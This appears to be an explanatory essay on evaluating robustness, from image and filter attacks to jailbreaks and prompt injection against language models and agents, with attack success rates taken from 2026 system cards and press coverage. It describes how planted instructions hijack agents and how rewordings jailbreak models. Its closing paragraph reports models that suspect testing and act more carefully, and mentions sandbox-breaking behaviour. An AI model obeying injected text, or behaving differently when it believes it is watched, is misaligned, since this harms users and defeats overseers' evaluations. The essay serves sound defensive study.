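The limit of 20 trial streams needs a justification. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computation, but a limit on queries can be realistic if the service enforces it. If a pirate can open a hundred accounts, the true limit is 2,000. The company would therefore benefit from a second test in which its own engineers attack the filter with full access. If the filter survives the same edits in that test, it should survive them from a pirate who knows less. If it fails, the company learns of a weakness, but not whether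 a pirate could find it with 20 attempts.

### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the evaluator tests 100 pirated streams, all of which the filter blocks when they are unedited. Attack A gets 30 of them through and attack B gets 25 through, including 10 that also get through with A. The filter fails on 45 streams in all (20 only with A, 15 only with B and 10 with either), so its robust accuracy is 55%. Reporting only the stronger attack, A, would overstate it as 70%.

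Let $c(a,x)$ be 1 if the filter still blocks stream $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For a set of streams $X$ and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\,\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} c(a,x) \;\le\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} c(a,x)$$

The left side takes the most harmful attack for each stream and gives 55%, while the right side takes the attack that is most harmful on average and gives 70%. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both recommend the calculation on the left, which matches the definition of robust accuracy.

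The evaluator can't recover the answer from the two totals alone. Robust accuracy would be 70% if B had worked only on streams where A also worked, and 45% if the two had never worked on the same stream. The evaluator therefore has to record the results for each stream. With only 100 streams, the 55% also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which doesn't account for attacks the evaluator did not think of.

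Combining results in this way assumes that the pirate can try both attacks on a stream or can tell beforehand which will work, which is plausible with twenty trial streams. But if the service permanently banned a pirate after the first blocked stream, and the pirate could not tell which attack would work, the best plan would be to use A every time. The filter would then stop 70% of such attempts, so 70% would be the right forecast. The 55% figure would still reflect the filter's weaknesses, but it would overstate how well this pirate could exploit them.

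### A standard procedure without a standard threat

The same procedure would work for a malware detector or a phone that recognises its owner's face. The evaluator states the threat model, runs at least the known attacks, designs new ones for the particular defence, checks that they work, combines the results input by input, and publishes the model and code so that others can look for stronger attacks. Researchers can agree on this procedure without agreeing on a single attacker, and the entries in the table would still differ for each product.

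RobustBench standardizes the evaluation procedure and, for each of its leaderboards, the perturbation set. Fixing the set makes models comparable, but a high rank is no evidence that the set resembles anything a real attacker would do.

Carlini and colleagues still think such tests are useful, because a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. This argument is convincing when the real attacker can make the same small changes with similar knowledge. It is less convincing for a pirate who films a television screen and can't control individual pixel values, or for a malware author who can't produce every list of features that would fool a detector.

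## What changes when the target is a language model or an agent?

A language model takes in text and returns text, so an attack on one often has no original input to stay close to and no single correct answer to compare the result with. The same model may write an essay in one conversation and answer a medical question in the next. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to read email or make purchases. Researchers still have to state who the attacker is and what the attacker may do, but most of what made results on images comparable, such as a shared perturbation set and a simple accuracy score, no longer applies.

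### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak in *Position* as text that bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to produce harmful content. The attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it reveal private information or take an action its user never requested.

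| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone other than the user |
| Victim | Usually other people, or the developer | Usually the user |
| What the attacker controls | Everything a user can type, and sometimes the model's parameters | Part of the material the model reads |
| What the attacker sees | Every answer | Often nothing, unless the attack works |
| Typical harm | Dangerous information | Stolen data or unauthorized actions |

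These differences affect which defences make sense. A company can close the account of someone who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but closing the account makes no sense when an agent has been hijacked, because its user has done nothing wrong. Asking users to approve every payment an agent makes may stop a prompt injection, but it won't stop a malicious user, who would approve the payment.

A model can also improve against prompt injection without improving against malicious users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious agentic requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

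### What the image setting provided

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, gives a general formula for how far an attacker can change a model's output:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{C}(x)} d_{out}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker may submit in place of $x$, and $d_{out}$ measures the difference between two outputs. For an image classifier, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ might be an L∞ ball, and $d_{out}$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. Any attempted attack gives a lower bound on $\delta^*$, and a proof can give an upper bound.

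In a jailbreak, $x$ has no obvious meaning. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers limited changes to images because the right answer depends on the image, so swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog is not an interesting attack. But working instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever text led the model to write them, so the attacker can submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of input unconstrained.

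Prompt injection keeps a little more of the structure of classic adversarial examples. If an attacker plants text in an email, for example, there is an original email without that text, and the user's request largely determines what the agent should do with it. But the attacker doesn't need to keep the altered email similar to the original.

The output is also harder to compare. Two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a sentence, and a language model doesn't return one fixed answer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

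$$f_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta(y_t \mid y_{t-1},\dots,y_1,x)$$

The same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. An attack therefore has a probability of success, so the number of attempts becomes an important part of the threat model.

Some researchers even let the attacker change the model itself. This makes sense for a language model, because the attacker may want one piece of dangerous information and not care if the altered model becomes worse at everything else. It would be pointless as a test of an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain the classifier can make it inaccurate.

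### Deciding whether an attack worked

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked by comparing the predicted label with the stored one, but checking a jailbreak requires deciding whether a piece of writing is harmful. Researchers at first searched the answers for fixed phrases. Most now ask another language model, called a judge, to decide.

Rando and colleagues list several problems with judges. Many count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the model. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have flagged and miss the ones the judge also misses, so a poor defence can get a nearly perfect score. Human judges don't fully solve these problems, because most people can't tell whether instructions for a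 bomb would work.

A judge's errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 harmful answers and 49 harmless ones, for a reported attack success rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. A later model with half the true rate would score about 5.9%, a drop of only about an eighth.

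Even a perfect judge would need a definition of a successful attack. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and the model repeats it, the answer is harmful but the user has gained nothing. Schwinn and colleagues add that some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a poor score may reflect a design choice more than a weakness under attack.

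Prompt injections are often easier to score. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email, a program can check whether the agent sent it. But the researcher first has to build a realistic environment with working tools and useful tasks for the agent, and each new task adds work.

The researcher also has to check that the defended model is still useful, since a model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, compared with 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. No fixed test set can cover everything people use a language model for, so these rates measure usefulness less completely than standard accuracy does for a classifier.

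### Finding the worst case

PGD works on images because an attacker can change pixel values in tiny steps and follow the gradient. Text is made of discrete words, so it can't be changed in tiny steps. The number of possible texts also grows exponentially with their length. Rando and colleagues report that people were still better than automatic methods at finding the worst inputs. The results of running a standard attack program against a language model may therefore reflect the program's limits more than the model's robustness.

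This also undermines one of the best checks on an image evaluation, which is that an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automatic attacks on language models often fail even though the attacker's budget is already unlimited. A low success rate could therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

Image defences such as adversarial training and mathematical proofs of robustness start from a stated perturbation set. Without one for language models, developers train on known attacks, add separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, or randomly alter the input before the model reads it. These methods may work well, but no one can say in advance which attacks they will stop. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attackers had defeated twelve published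 defences, most at success rates above 90%.

Outside researchers may not be able to keep doing this kind of checking. Schwinn and colleagues note that researchers broke more than fifty defences for image models with adaptive attacks, but expect fewer re-evaluations for language models because the experiments cost so much. Many leading models also run only on their developers' servers. The developer can change the model or add a filter without telling anyone, so a researcher who repeats an old experiment can't be sure the system is the same.

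### Should researchers choose easier problems?

Rando and colleagues conclude that the field now studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones it failed to solve, and they warn that another decade of work may bring little progress. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped to break many of the image defences. The group sees exposing a real security problem and advancing scientific understanding as the two good reasons to write a paper. A paper that exposes a security problem can define harm loosely if the danger is clear. For papers that aim to advance understanding, the group recommends small, formal problems.

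Schwinn and colleagues make a similar case and give two examples. A researcher could test only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one particular hidden input. An attack that reveals the key has clearly succeeded, and researchers know beforehand that a successful input exists, so if every attack fails, the attacks are too weak. This restores something like the unlimited-budget check, which researchers lost when the target became a language model. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards, and open models whose versions don't change.

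Their paper includes a serious objection to this plan. Real attackers face a whole system, with filters, monitoring and limits on use, and a test of the model alone may miss the system's strengths and weaknesses. Researchers have also found weaknesses by hand that the automatic attacks of the time had missed, and that a narrow test would probably have missed too.

Research on images supports both sides. A common test showed real progress on CIFAR-10, but the protection it measured carried over poorly to other kinds of change. The withheld-key test seems a good way to compare attack programs, but passing it would be weak evidence that a banking agent is safe to deploy.

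Some researchers think language models are easier to defend than image classifiers, because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs in every context, while a classifier must label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, some of which look harmless on their own. Schwinn and colleagues see one new opportunity for defense, because a second model can examine the meaning of text. Classifiers that screen requests and answers have done well in experiments, whereas most attempts to detect altered images failed.

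### How far does the feature theory carry over?

The features account could apply to refusals. Let the label be +1 for requests a model should refuse and −1 for requests it should answer. In safety training examples, harmful requests may share a vocabulary or tone that predicts the label but isn't what makes them harmful. If a user can remove that vocabulary or tone without changing the purpose of the request, it behaves like a useful, non-robust feature, with $\Delta$ as the set of rewordings that keep the purpose. Schwinn and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which simple rewordings jailbroke most leading models, which is consistent with this account.

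It is still only an analogy. Ilyas and colleagues had much stronger evidence for images, because networks trained on altered pictures with apparently wrong labels could classify normal pictures. The equivalent experiment would alter harmless requests until a model refused them, train a second model on the results, and test whether it refused harmful requests. Neither position paper reports such an experiment. The experiment would also be hard to run cleanly, since someone would have to confirm that every altered request was still harmless.

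The transfer of attacks between models is also suggestive evidence. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that attacks designed on open models also worked on large proprietary ones. Models that learn from similar text may well pick up similar fragile patterns, but transfer doesn't prove that they do, because superposition can also cause transfer. Some of the proprietary models later resisted the same attacks, and Schwinn and colleagues say it is unclear whether the developers made the models more robust or hid the weakness behind some other measure.

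Prompt injection fits the theory less well. The planted text is often an ordinary instruction that anyone could understand. The model correctly identifies it as an instruction but mistakenly obeys someone who has no authority to give it. A pattern that people don't perceive can't explain that mistake, although it might help explain attacks that use gibberish-looking text.

### One attempt or a hundred

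If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a defence stops 99% of attempts ($p = 0.01$) and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times ($k = 100$) has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$ of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts don't closely follow the formula for independent attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred.

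A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the average chance of success per attempt is again 1%, but one situation in ten has a 10% chance and the other nine have none. After a hundred attempts in each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak one and failed in the others, so the overall success rate is about 10%. An attacker who learns from each failure may instead have a better chance on the next attempt, so the true figure can also exceed 63%. Evaluators therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly.

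Evaluators also have to say what they are counting. In a 2025 test of its browser agent, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher. If each attack had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 76% of the time.

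How much a single success matters depends on the attacker. Someone who jailbreaks a model can save the answer and never needs to repeat the attack, while someone who plants an instruction on a popular web page gets a new attempt each time an agent reads it. If 0.2% of those attempts succeed, the attacker would hijack two agents per thousand visits on average.

### What recent system cards show

A system card is a report on a model's capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with the model's release. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It treated malicious users and prompt injection separately, and divided the prompt injection tests into attacks by outside testers and attacks on coding, computer use and web browsing.

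Earlier results show why this division is useful. The browser figures for Opus 4.5 below are Anthropic's own. The others come from VentureBeat's coverage of the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 and the May card for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Product surface | What the rate counts | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Each attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
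| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | First attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Any success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it worked through a graphical interface. A single score for the model would have hidden this difference. The safeguards also helped far more in the browser test of Opus 4.8 than in the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6.

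Comparing attack success rates from different cards is risky, even when both come from the same company. Opus 4.8 seems more vulnerable than the older Opus 4.5, but the attacks and environments probably differed. Within the later test, the rate fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

By July 2026 the browser figure had reached zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These scenarios are not a random sample of the situations an agent meets, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often. Even if they were a random sample, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with the result.

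Attackers did sometimes succeed on Gray Swan's broader benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps are large, but Anthropic published the comparison and helped create the test. According to TechFeed, the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the top score.

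A developer can train against a known set of attacks, so results from an attacker who adapts are stronger evidence of robustness. The two kinds of test can give different results. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in graphical computer use.

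Test results for malicious requests also vary by product. Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests in a chat test that used nearly the same standing instructions as Anthropic's website. It refused 84.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and about 82.6% as a computer-use agent. The requests differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the product alone. But Anthropic found that the website's standing instructions made Opus 5's responses to harmful requests safer than they were when outside developers' software used the model without those instructions. A company that builds its own product on the model can't assume it will get the website's results.

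Other developers' figures are harder to compare with these. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reports a test of prompt injection on one surface, connectors, using attacks that OpenAI already knew about. VentureBeat notes that the card gives a robustness score, where higher is better. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That would be impressive for Google if true, but PromptArmor is promoting its own test.

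Falling attack success rates within one test suggest that known attacks are becoming less effective. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in worst-case security. The 2026 figures are much better than the ones they had, but still cover only particular attackers with a limited number of attempts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

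Governments now have some influence on these evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped develop the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic also uses outside evaluators under the framework it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. These arrangements bring in outside testers, but they don't standardize the attacker or the number of attempts across developers' cards.

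Language models are harder to evaluate than image classifiers because they can suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the test will overstate how often it refuses in real use, and adding more test cases of the same kind won't correct the error.
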